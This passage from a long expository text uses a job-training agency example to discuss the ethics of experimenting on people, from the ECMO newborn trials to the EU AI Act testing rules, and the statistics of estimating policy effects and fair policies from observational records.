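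This rule can easily produce such a lopsided result. Suppose that ECMO saves every baby and conventional treatment saves none. Every outcome then adds an ECMO ball, so the chance of drawing conventional treatment falls from 1/2 for the first baby to 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. On average, only about two of the ten babies get conventional treatment, and there is a 36% chance that at most one does. The better the new treatment is, the fewer babies the rule assigns to the comparison group. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls, but even three pairs would have raised the average only to about three babies.

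They nevertheless concluded that the trial proved ECMO's benefit. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) explains why others doubted this. The only baby on conventional treatment was the sickest in the trial. The team had not published the data behind its estimate that 80% would die without ECMO. Doctors most often considered ECMO for babies with high blood pressure in the lungs, and another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with this condition had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

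Ware and his medical colleagues at Harvard thought this evidence too weak to justify routine use. They searched the files of two hospitals and found that 11 of the 13 babies with a severe form of the condition in 1982 and 1983 had died. To limit the deaths in a new trial, they planned to randomise babies evenly until four had died on one treatment, then give all later babies the other. When they reached that limit, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment had died and all nine on ECMO had lived. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 lived.

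| Trial | Conventional treatment: babies | Deaths | ECMO: babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (1985) | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Harvard, randomised stage (1989) | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Harvard, second stage (1989) | 0 | – | 20 | 1 |
| United Kingdom (1996) | 92 | 54 | 93 | 30 |

The Harvard trial also shows how old records can mislead. In the records, 85% of the 13 babies on conventional treatment had died, but in the trial only 40% did. With so few babies, chance could explain the difference. But Ware also admits that his team had found those 13 by looking for a subgroup with high mortality. ECMO would have looked even better than it did in the trial if the team had compared it only with those records.

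Ware stopped randomising after 19 babies because he thought it hard to defend going on. A standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. He also did a Bayesian calculation that began with equal chances that ECMO was better, worse or no different, and ended with about a 1% chance that it was worse and an 89% chance that it was better. Still, his randomised stage was only one baby smaller than an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group, which would have been large enough to detect the difference he expected. He had avoided the ordinary design because eight or more babies might have died on conventional treatment.

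In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry objected that randomising these babies at all was unethical, because he thought the Michigan trial and the older records had already shown that ECMO worked. His objection raises a difficulty for clinical equipoise. Freedman's test would permit a trial because experts disagreed about ECMO, but some of those experts thought their colleagues no longer had a good reason to disagree.

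Both American trials also departed from the usual practice on consent. The researchers first assigned treatments by random draw, then sought consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. They argued that standard treatment needs no special consent, and that agreeing to frightening surgery their baby might not get would distress parents. But this left the other parents unaware that there had been a draw. Two ethics boards approved the Harvard design, though Ware concedes that withholding the information raises difficult questions.

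Doctors remained divided, so the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group ran a much larger trial, reported in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). Fifty-five hospitals enrolled 185 babies between 1993 and 1995. The trial randomly assigned each baby either to transfer to one of five specialist centres for possible ECMO or to stay put for conventional treatment. In the ECMO group, 30 of 93 babies died, compared with 54 of 92 in the conventional group. The organisers stopped the trial early on the advice of an independent committee monitoring the results.

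If babies in the conventional group had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 30 of them would have died instead of 54. The difference of 24 deaths overstates the trial's harm if some of those babies would never have reached an ECMO centre without the trial, but it still gives an idea of how many lives can be lost by waiting for firm evidence.

The rule that protected babies in Michigan probably helped to make the later trials necessary. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that the imbalance in the Michigan trial was one motive for the Harvard trial, and that the controversy discouraged researchers from using such rules for about 20 years. If the ten randomised babies in Michigan had been split evenly, four more would have received conventional treatment, and about three of those four would have died at the death rate the team expected. Avoiding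 those deaths mattered, but 58 babies later died on conventional treatment in the Harvard and UK trials, and a more convincing first trial might have prevented some of those deaths.

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002) pooled these three trials with another small American one. ECMO reduced the risk of death by more than half, but that estimate rested overwhelmingly on the UK data. The UK trial also made it possible to check whether ECMO saved babies only to leave them severely disabled. At four years, the combined risk of death or severe disability was 38% lower in the ECMO group.

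Some would still give the Michigan trial more credit. *The Story of ECMO* calls it the critical clinical trial and says ECMO became standard practice for newborns between 1980 and 2000. But random allocation has remained rare in this field. *Pediatric ECMO Research* counts about 377 studies of ECMO in newborns and children in 2017 and finds that the overwhelming majority of such studies are observational.

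The agency could not usefully copy the urn. Bartlett and colleagues chose it partly because they learned each baby's outcome soon after the draw. An applicant may take months to find work, so the agency could enrol all 200 people before the first result changed anyone's odds.

### Experiments run by software

The hospital committees that approved these trials could read in advance what the babies might receive and when random assignment would end, but a learning algorithm revises its choices while it runs. Bird and colleagues argue that experiments that software runs by itself pose distinct risks, which are urgent because large populations depend on the services involved, such as transport and healthcare. They also warn that common ways of reducing these risks do not always work on such systems. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), the page for the project behind their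 paper, reported very little debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments are designed.

Obtaining consent would be one difficulty for the agency. In a fixed trial, it can tell every applicant that the chance of getting B is one in five. If an algorithm updates after each result, the chance for applicant 600 depends on the results for the previous 599, so the agency cannot state it on a form written in advance. Fair selection is also harder to check, since an algorithm can concentrate its trials on one group without anyone planning it.

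### Police technology as an experiment

People can also be experimented on without anyone calling it an experiment. Joh (2022), in *Reckless Automation in Policing*, argues that American police forces try out predictive software and face recognition on communities much as researchers try treatments on subjects. The Los Angeles police used the word "dosage" for the time officers spent at places picked by a prediction program. Joh objects that these trials often take place where the police presence is already heavy. The resulting stops and arrests fall disproportionately on Black, brown and low-income people, who have little political power to object. She wants the evaluation to start with the people affected instead of the technology, but she does not say that police software is literally a medical experiment or that research boards should apply their rules to it directly.

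Chicago's gunshot detectors exposed residents to the risks of an experiment, but the city had not said beforehand what result would count as failure. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, found in 2021 that the detectors covered the twelve police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents. The city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that only 9.1% of police responses turned up evidence of a gun offence. The city still renewed the contract in 2021.

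### The case for running the trial anyway

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues in a post for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) that refusing to run trials does not necessarily protect people if an untested policy is itself an experiment on everyone it reaches. People object when a company applies policy A to some customers and policy B to others without their consent, yet accept it when someone in charge imposes A on everyone based on intuition. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion. She thinks a trial without consent is sometimes the more ethical choice.

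Suppose the agency's director can move all 1,000 applicants to B tomorrow. If B places 40%, 100 fewer people will get jobs, and the agency may never notice because nobody will be left on A for comparison. A trial of B on 200 people would leave 20 fewer with jobs and have a fair chance of revealing the problem.

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often judged it inappropriate to compare two policies in a randomised experiment, even when they found it acceptable to impose either one on everybody. They objected even when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other. But in *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the policies in it, so it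 isn't clear how general the aversion is.

Meyer's argument works only if the director would be entitled to impose B on everyone. If nobody has any evidence that B works, imposing it would be wrong too, and the agency can keep A. A lottery also overrides what a caseworker knows about a particular person, which is a loss when that knowledge is good. The argument is strongest when an organisation will change its policy anyway, or when it has no better grounds for the current policy than for the new one.

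Douglas MacKay adapts equipoise to government programmes in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018). He requires each policy in a trial to be at least in equipoise with the best proven policy that is morally acceptable and feasible for the government. An agency could not justify testing policy A against policy B if it could feasibly adopt a third policy that had already proved better than both.

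A lottery can sometimes be fair even without equipoise, as MacKay and Emma Cohn argue in *Public Policy Experiments without Equipoise* (2023). Suppose everyone believes that B is better, but the agency can pay for only 200 places. Some applicants have to miss out, and a lottery gives every applicant the same chance. Those who stay on A lose nothing because of the research. This defence fails if the agency created the shortage to get a comparison group, or if some applicants have a stronger claim to a place, for example because they have been out of work for years.

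In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005), the philosopher John Harris argues that people have a duty to take part in research because those who accept its benefits without contributing are free riders. He also appeals to the duty to prevent serious harm to others when the burden of doing so is small. The agency's applicants do benefit from what happened to people before them. Jonas, however, thought that progress was normally an optional goal, which gave society no right to conscript individuals.

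If Harris is right, the duty falls on everyone who benefits, including the taxpayers who fund the agency and the employers who hire from it. It is hard to see why unemployed people should fulfil it for everyone else by giving up jobs. The duty seems better suited to small burdens, such as an extra interview.

### Objections to using records

A study of existing records passes most of these tests more easily than an experiment, because nobody has to receive a worse course to produce the data. But applicants told the agency about their health, debts and families to get help. They did not agree to let it use those details to build a policy that might turn away people like them. Data & Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*, written during a revision of the US research rules, discusses the reuse of data and the risk of re-identification. It argues that decisions to include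 or exclude data science should rest on sound reasoning about risks to people and about social justice.

The agency may be unable to trace thousands of past applicants to ask their permission. It can still remove names, limit who sees the files, announce the study and let people withdraw their data. These steps reduce the risk and show some respect for the applicants, but they don't amount to consent.

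Merely observing people can also be a grave wrong. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis. Joh recounts that it offered them treatment for "bad blood", along with meals and medical exams, but the researchers were observing the effects of untreated syphilis. They deceived the men about their illness and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure.

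The deception and the withheld cure make Tuskegee far worse than an analysis of old files. Still, the agency could do something similar on a smaller scale. If its files give strong evidence that A is failing group 2, and it keeps sending group 2 to A while it gathers another year of data, it can't excuse itself by saying it ran no experiment.

### What the law requires

The main US rule on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, which, as Joh explains, applies to federally funded research and includes requirements for informed consent. It defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to compare two ways of screening job applicants is usually outside the rule. Privately funded research may still fall under other laws, such as those on trials of drugs and medical devices. A job-training agency that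 only wants to improve its own service may also be outside the Common Rule.

The Common Rule exempts many federally supported studies of public benefit and service programmes from full review, provided that the responsible department lists them publicly before they start. For studies within the rule, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would not be practicable otherwise. Researchers can often reuse existing files without consent if they record the data without readily identifying anyone. The rule also excludes data that authorities collect for criminal investigations, so it offers little protection against the police experiments that concern Joh.

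The European Union's AI Act has more specific rules, but they apply only to AI systems. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assign people to vocational training institutions can count as high-risk. A national authority must approve the provider's testing plan, and the test can normally last no more than six months, extendable once by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

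Article 61 requires participants' informed and freely given consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement is exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, which are separate from these rules on testing and consent.

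A European agency that let a new AI system assign applicants to A or B might therefore need every participant's consent. If it assigned them by lottery instead, the AI Act would not apply, though just as many of them could miss out on a job.

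## Checking whether the records can answer the question

Suppose the agency puts off a trial and instead examines its files on 1,000 past applicants, half of whom took course A and half course B. Of those who took B, 52% found work, compared with 38% of those who took A. The files also show which applicants had work experience before they came to the agency.

| Past applicants | Took A | Found work after A | Took B | Found work after B |
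|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 experienced | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| 500 inexperienced | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 190 (38%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

A did 10 points better than B among both experienced and inexperienced applicants. B has the higher overall rate only because experience is a confounder. Caseworkers sent B most of the experienced applicants, who find work more easily whichever course they take.

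The agency can correct for this by working out what would have happened if everyone had taken the same course. Half of the applicants are experienced, so A would have placed 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, and B would have placed 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. This gives the agency the figure for B without running a trial.

But the 40% is correct only if there is no unmeasured confounder, there is overlap, and the action in the files is well defined. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives these three conditions in their standard form.

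### Unmeasured confounders

Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome a person would have after action $a$, whether or not they received it. There is no unmeasured confounder if, among people with the same sensitive attribute $S$ and other recorded characteristics $X$, the action they got had nothing to do with these possible outcomes:

$$Y(a)\perp A\mid S,X.$$

At the agency, this means caseworkers' choices among experienced applicants were as good as random. If caseworkers steered more motivated applicants to A, part of A's 10-point lead comes from motivation.

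This assumption can't be verified from the records alone, because they don't show how someone who took A would have done on B. Kallus and Zhou (2018) call it fundamentally unverifiable in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. They also point out that the error can go either way. A drug looks less effective than it is if doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients, but it may look effective for everyone if they prescribe it only to those it suits best.

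The agency can still look for warning signs. One check is to compare the groups on something the course could not have changed, such as earnings two years before the applicant arrived. If people on A had higher past earnings than people on B with the same experience, the two groups differed from the start, and the agency has to adjust for past earnings too. Finding no difference is encouraging but proves little, because the groups could still differ in motivation, which may not show up in past earnings.

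For the rest, the agency should ask its caseworkers what they looked at when they made their choices, and read the forms and guidelines they used at the time. If they relied on an impression from the interview that they never wrote down, the files are missing a likely confounder. Kallus and Zhou describe a similar problem in medicine, where insurance claims contain diagnostic codes but not doctors' notes on how severe a case was, while electronic medical records contain more of what guided the doctor. Electronic records therefore make the assumption more plausible, but they don't guarantee it.

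Adjusting for more variables can make the comparison worse, as it would if the agency adjusted for attendance. If B bores people and they stop coming, poor attendance is part of B's effect, and comparing only people who attended equally well would hide it.

### Overlap

The propensity score, $e(a\mid s,x)$, is the chance that someone with characteristics $s$ and $x$ received action $a$ under the baseline policy. Overlap requires this chance to be above zero for every kind of person and every action the agency wants to compare.

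This condition is easier to check, because the agency can count how many people in each group received each option. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital programme that only tertiary hospitals, which provide specialist care, have used. A table of programme use by hospital type shows the gap as an empty cell. A regression that adjusts for hospital type may still produce an estimate, because it can rely on the assumption that the programme works equally well everywhere. With many characteristics, a table becomes too large to read, so analysts estimate each person's propensity score and look for scores close to 0 or 1.

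Someone who knows the agency has to explain why a cell is empty. If few inexperienced applicants came from one district and none happened to take B, more years of files may fill the gap. But if B required a driving licence, nobody without one could have taken it, and more files from the same period won't help.

Adjusting for more characteristics helps guard against confounders but makes overlap harder. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 1,024 possible groups, more than the agency has files. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes this trade-off and notes that where data are sparse, analysts must rely on smoothing or on assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Some actions may also be missing from the records because they were expensive or raised ethical concerns.

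The Swiss jobseeker records show how much overlap can matter even in a large dataset. Bearth and colleagues restricted their analysis to German-speaking cantons, which have about two thirds of the population, because overlap was poor nationwide. They then removed another 7.6% to 9.8% of the people in each of their three subsamples. Even so, their policy with no limits on fairness or complexity would have sent 62.9% of the test sample to computer courses, while caseworkers had sent only 1.4%, or fewer than 200 people. The predicted benefit for a majority of jobseekers therefore depends heavily on how well a model generalizes from a small and possibly unusual group.

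### A well-defined action

The files must also describe an action the agency could repeat. If "course B" meant six weeks with an experienced teacher in one office and two weeks online in another, the 40% is an average over two different courses and may not be accurate for either. The Swiss data group local and foreign language courses together, so a recommendation to take "a language course" could mean German for a newcomer or English for a native speaker.

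Searching the files for differences in length, provider or location will reveal some of these problems. But only staff are likely to know that the best teacher left last year, or that caseworkers used to enter people as "B" if they enrolled but never attended.

The calculation also assumes that one person's course does not affect another's outcome. That may be reasonable when 500 people took B over several years. If the agency sends everyone to B at once, classes may grow and graduates may compete for the same jobs. B could then place fewer than 40%, even if the analysis of the files was correct.

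### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

The agency has so far calculated a separate placement rate for each kind of applicant and averaged them. Outcome regression, also called the direct method, does this with a model. The model $\hat\mu(a,s,x)$ predicts the outcome of each action for each person, and the agency averages its predictions under the new policy $\pi$:

$$\hat V_{\text{reg}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i,x_i)\,\hat\mu(a,s_i,x_i).$$

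Inverse probability weighting reaches the answer without predicting outcomes. It counts each person more heavily the less likely they were to get the action they got:

$$\hat V_{\text{ipw}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i,x_i)}{\hat e(a_i\mid s_i,x_i)}\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ found work and 0 otherwise. Take the policy "everyone gets A". Experienced applicants had a 20% chance of A, so each of the 100 who took it has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and stands in for five experienced applicants. Inexperienced applicants had an 80% chance, so each has a weight of 1.25. People who took B have a weight of zero. The total is 70 × 5 + 120 × 1.25 = 500 jobs among 1,000 applicants, or 50%. For "everyone gets B" it is 240 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 400 jobs, or 40%. These are the same answers as before.

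The two methods fail in different ways. Outcome regression is wrong if the model of outcomes is wrong, and weighting is wrong if the propensity scores are. A doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts with the regression and then adds a weighted average of the regression's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{dr}}(\pi)=\hat V_{\text{reg}}(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i,x_i)}{\hat e(a_i\mid s_i,x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(a_i,s_i,x_i)\big).$$

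Suppose an analyst leaves experience out of the outcome model and predicts a 38% chance of finding work for everyone on A. The model predicts 38 jobs for the 100 experienced people who took A, but 70 found work, so the prediction is 32 too low. It predicts 152 jobs for the 400 inexperienced people who took A, but 120 found work, so the prediction is 32 too high. With the correct weights, 5 for experienced people and 1.25 for inexperienced people, the correction is (32 × 5 − 32 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.12. Adding 12 percentage points to 38% gives the correct 50%.

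Suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst gives everyone a 50% chance of A. Weighting alone would give 190 × 2/1,000 = 38%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 50%, because the regression's errors cancel out within each kind of applicant, so there is nothing to correct. If the analyst leaves experience out of both models, the estimate falls to 38%. The same happens if the agency never recorded experience, so double robustness protects against a badly built model but not against an unmeasured confounder.

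Nabi and colleagues likewise distinguish between confounding, bias from a misspecified model, and past injustice already reflected in the data. Even a perfect estimate of how A and B affected group 2 would include the effects of, for example, employers who refused to hire people from that group.

### Small chances and small groups

A weight of 5 causes little trouble, but a weight of 100 does. If $n$ applicants of one kind had a chance $e$ of taking A, about $ne$ of them took it, and the standard error of their placement rate $\mu$ is roughly

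$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n\,e}}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 files come from 800 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and half of each group is experienced. The table shows how precisely the agency could estimate A's 70% placement rate for experienced applicants in each group if caseworkers had chosen A less often.

| Chance of A | Group 1: people on A | Group 1: standard error | Group 2: people on A | Group 2: standard error |
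|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 5 points | 20 | 10 points |
| 5% | 20 | 10 points | 5 | 20 points |
| 1% | 4 | 23 points | 1 | 46 points |

Both groups have the same propensity scores, yet group 2's error is always twice as large because it has a quarter as many people. With a 1% chance of A, there is a 37% chance that nobody in group 2 took it. If only one person did, that person's outcome counts for a hundred people, so the estimated placement rate is either 0% or 100%.

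A useful summary is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. For "everyone gets A", the 500 people who took A have an effective sample size of 320. The reduction can be much larger in real records. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) restricted its data to people with a fair chance of either treatment, starting with a cutoff of 1%. In one of the restricted samples, the effective size was still only about 25% to 35% of the original number.

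Changing the method rarely solves the problem. In simulations for *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026), almost all methods did badly when overlap was low, even though each had a correctly specified model. Many analysts cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. The capped weights belong to people who received an action that was rare for people like them. If most of them are in group 2, capping makes the agency's overall estimate look more reliable while making the estimate for group 2 worse. The agency should therefore report, for each group, the number of people on each course, the largest weight and the effective sample size.

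### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis replaces the question of whether a hidden confounder exists with the question of how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou use a version called the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far the estimated chance of an action, $e$, can be from the true chance, $e^*$, for a person with a particular possible outcome:

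$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

$\Gamma=1$ means there is no hidden confounding, and $\Gamma=2$ means a hidden factor could double or halve the odds of getting the action. For a given $\Gamma$, a person with an ordinary weight of $w=1/e$ could have a true weight anywhere between $1+(w-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(w-1)$. The analyst picks the weights in this range that are worst for the conclusion and divides by their total, so that the result is still a weighted average.

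For the agency, the worst case for A is that caseworkers gave A to people who were going to do well on A and B to people who were going to do badly on B. So the lowest possible weights go to people who found work after A and the highest to those who didn't, with the reverse for B. A still leads by 45.5% to 44.2% at $\Gamma=1.2$, but B leads by 45.2% to 44.4% at $\Gamma=1.25$, so the conclusion can reverse at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.23.

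That is a weak confounder. For an experienced applicant with a 20% chance of A, a $\Gamma$ of 1.25 means that the true chance could be anywhere from about 17% to 24%. Analysts often judge whether such a figure is plausible by leaving out a recorded characteristic and checking how much the odds change. If they left out experience, every applicant would seem to have a 50% chance of A, when the true chance was 20% or 80%, so the odds would change by a factor of four. A hidden trait far less influential than experience could therefore reverse the result. The worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that the trait is as strongly related as possible to who would find work, but the agency would still be unwise to abolish B based on these files alone.

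More files of the same kind would not help much. Ten times as many would reduce the standard error of the 10-point difference from about 3.5 points to 1.1, but the uncertainty due to $\Gamma$ would stay the same.

Kallus and Zhou build this worst case into the choice of a policy. Their method compares each candidate policy with a benchmark, such as the current standard of care, and picks the one that does best relative to it under the least favourable weights. If the analyst has chosen a large enough $\Gamma$ and the benchmark is one of the candidates, the chosen policy can do worse than the benchmark only by a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. If no candidate clearly beats the benchmark, the method keeps the benchmark.

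They tested this on hormone therapy for menopause, using records of 48,458 women to learn policies and a randomised trial with 13,594 women to check them. The outcome was blood pressure combined with an invented bonus for the treatment's other benefits. With one moderate bonus, two ordinary methods produced policies that did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of $\Gamma$. When the bonus was so large that nearly everyone benefited, the robust method did worse than an ordinary one because it treated too few women, and would have left some without a treatment that helped them.

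*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the same limit on confounding with doubly robust scores. None of these methods determines $\Gamma$, which remains a judgement about how the caseworkers worked.

### Decision-makers assigned by chance

Records sometimes contain randomness that nobody put there for research. Suppose the agency assigns each new applicant to whichever caseworker is next on a rota. One caseworker likes B and sends 70% of applicants there, while another sends only 30%. Because of the rota, their applicants are alike on average, even in motivation. If 43% of the first caseworker's applicants find work and 47% of the second's do, the effect of B is

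$$\frac{43\%-47\%}{0.7-0.3}=-10\text{ points}.$$

This method compares caseworkers, not people who took A with people who took B, so it doesn't matter why a caseworker chose B for a particular person. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) gives a practical guide to the method, which researchers have applied to judges, doctors and patent examiners. If the rota runs separately in each office, the agency has to compare caseworkers within an office. If it has many caseworkers with few applicants each, it should leave an applicant out when calculating how often their own caseworker chose B, or some of the original confounding will return.

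The weak point is the assumption that caseworkers affect applicants' job prospects only through the choice of course. A caseworker who prefers course B might also be better at phoning employers. This is a serious worry at a job-training agency, where caseworkers help each applicant in many ways.

This is less of a worry for bail judges in New York City, who make one decision in a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied 595,186 cases handled by 268 of these judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges rotated between shifts, and defendants usually had their hearing soon after arrest, so it was hard for anyone to choose a judge. The researchers checked whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was and found no clear sign that they did, although the result for Black defendants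 was fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.101, against 0.300 for white defendants). They acknowledge that nobody can test whether judges affect misconduct only through release.

Within the same court and shift, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again if released. The records show such misconduct only for defendants who were released, so the overall risk in each group is unknown. Because the rota gives each judge an ordinary mix of defendants, the records of a judge who released everyone would show that risk. No judge did, so the researchers looked at how misconduct rose from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

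Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, repeated the analysis using published totals, so readers can follow the arithmetic. With a straight-line trend, 40.0% of Black defendants and 33.5% of white defendants would commit misconduct if released. Judges released 69.7% of Black defendants; 22.9% of all Black defendants were released and committed misconduct, and 46.8% were released and did not. Since 60% of Black defendants would not commit misconduct if released, judges released 46.8/60 = 78% of this low-risk group. The same calculation gives 84% for low-risk white defendants. Among those who would commit misconduct, judges released 57% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants. Weighting the two gaps by how common each type is shows that judges released white defendants at a rate 5.4 percentage points higher than equally risky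 Black defendants.

Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate was 4.2 points, about 62% of the original gap. Kolesár and colleagues also dropped the trend and relied only on the random assignment of judges. This gave a range of 4.0 to 8.2 points, or 1.0 to 9.6 after allowing for sampling error. The finding that judges treated equally risky defendants differently therefore doesn't depend on how the trend line is drawn.

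The same records are much less informative about some new policies. If the city gave all cases to the most lenient tenth of judges, the misconduct rate would rise by about 5.6 percentage points among Black defendants and 3.8 among white defendants, since those judges' results are already in the data. But if the city told the other judges to release as many people as the lenient ones do, the misconduct rate among the extra people released could be anywhere from 0% to 100% based on random assignment alone, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge had ever released. Kolesár and colleagues could narrow that range to between 45% and 58% for Black defendants only by assuming that New York judges disagree roughly as rarely as judges who sat together on panels in São Paulo.

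Many other studies assume that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how lenient they are. Tests often reject this assumption, and *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) treats a rejection as a sign that the assumptions are too strict for the data. The agency would face a similar limit, because its rota can show B's effect on applicants about whom caseworkers disagree, but not on those whom every caseworker would send to A.

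### When to stop

Any of these findings should make the agency stop, at least for the applicants it affects:

- Caseworkers chose courses partly on something that affects job prospects and that nobody wrote down, and no rota or other accident assigned applicants to them at random.
- After every available adjustment, B still seems to have changed something that happened before the course began.
- The new policy would send a kind of applicant to a course that none of them has ever taken. The agency can leave those applicants under current practice and learn a policy for the rest, but it should say that it has done so.
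- The result for either group depends on a handful of people, so that removing two or three files changes which course looks better.
- A hidden confounder no stronger than one the caseworkers themselves consider likely would reverse the conclusion.
- The course the agency would offer now is not the one in the files.

More files from the same caseworkers would help only where the trouble is that too few people took one of the courses.

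## Learning a fair policy from the records

Suppose the agency also offers interview coaching, and its records on coaching pass the checks. Next year it will have 1,000 applicants and 300 coaching places. Without coaching, 50% of the 800 people in group 1 would find work, compared with 40% of the 200 people in group 2. Judging from the records, coaching would raise these rates by 12 percentage points in group 1 and 8 percentage points in group 2.

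To get as many people as possible into work, the agency would coach only group 1, where each place adds more jobs. That would add 300 × 0.12 = 36 jobs, but it would widen the gap between the groups from 10 points to 14.5. Other ways of sharing the places add fewer jobs and leave a smaller gap.

| Rule | Coached, group 1 | Coached, group 2 | Extra jobs | Placement rate, group 1 | Placement rate, group 2 | Gap |
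|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | 300 | 0 | 36 | 54.5% | 40% | 14.5 points |
| Same share of each group | 240 | 60 | 33.6 | 53.6% | 42.4% | 11.2 points |
| Same average gain | 218 | 82 | 32.7 | 53.3% | 43.3% | 10 points |
| Group 2 first | 100 | 200 | 28 | 51.5% | 48% | 3.5 points |

Moving one place from group 1 to group 2 loses 0.04 of a job and narrows the gap by 0.055 points. Narrowing the gap by one point therefore loses about 0.73 of a job, and going from the widest gap in the table to the narrowest loses eight jobs. The agency can calculate this trade-off from its records, but someone still has to decide whether a narrower gap is worth the lost jobs.

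### Equal treatment or equal results

Coaching the same share of each group satisfies action fairness, but it slightly widens the gap in placement rates because coaching helps group 1 more. Outcome fairness can mean giving both groups the same average gain, here about 3.3 points, which leaves the original gap unchanged. It can also mean narrowing the gap, which the agency does by coaching everyone in group 2 before anyone in group 1.

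Action fairness also has more than one version. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that people who differ only in the sensitive attribute have the same chance of each action. Frauen and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which also requires the action to be statistically independent of the attribute. Suppose the agency coaches everyone without a diploma, which is 20% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. This rule passes the looser test, because people with the same qualifications get the same treatment, but it fails the stricter one because group 2 gets coaching two and a half times as often.

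Equal treatment matters most where the law requires it. Frauen and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Housing Act, which forbid discrimination by sex, race and other attributes. Such laws may prevent an organisation from reserving places for one group, so the agency should check what the law allows before it compares policies.

Equal treatment can still lead to very unequal results. Bian and colleagues point out that a training programme may admit two groups equally, while some participants have no transport, have to care for relatives or run out of money before they finish. In their data on one such programme, members of one group were almost 20% less likely to get an internship than members of another.

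Action fairness can even create a gap where there was none. Frauen and colleagues give an example about student loans. A student scores 1 if their salary later rises, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. Half of the men and half of the women have high grades. Men with high grades score 1 with a loan and 0 without one, while women with high grades score −1 with a loan and 1 without. Students with low grades do better without a loan. The best policy lends only to men with high grades, and every student then scores 1. An action-fair policy has to treat men and women with high grades alike, and the best one lends to all of them. Men still average 1, but women average 0. If the policy must also give men and women equal average scores, the lender has to choose a third of the students with high grades by lottery, and both groups average 2/3. The example is contrived, but it shows that adding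 fairness conditions can leave both men and women worse off on average than a policy that was already fair in its results.

Equal results aren't always the right aim. Gultchin and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to treat patients, where it may be best to save as many lives as possible, even if one group recovers more often. With wealth, a decision maker might accept a smaller total to narrow the gap between groups. Gultchin and colleagues do not think an algorithm should choose between these aims.

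### Limiting how an action's effect differs by group

Gultchin and colleagues start by splitting the expected outcome into three parts:

$$\mu(a,s,x)=f(s,x)+g(a,s,x)+h(a,x).$$

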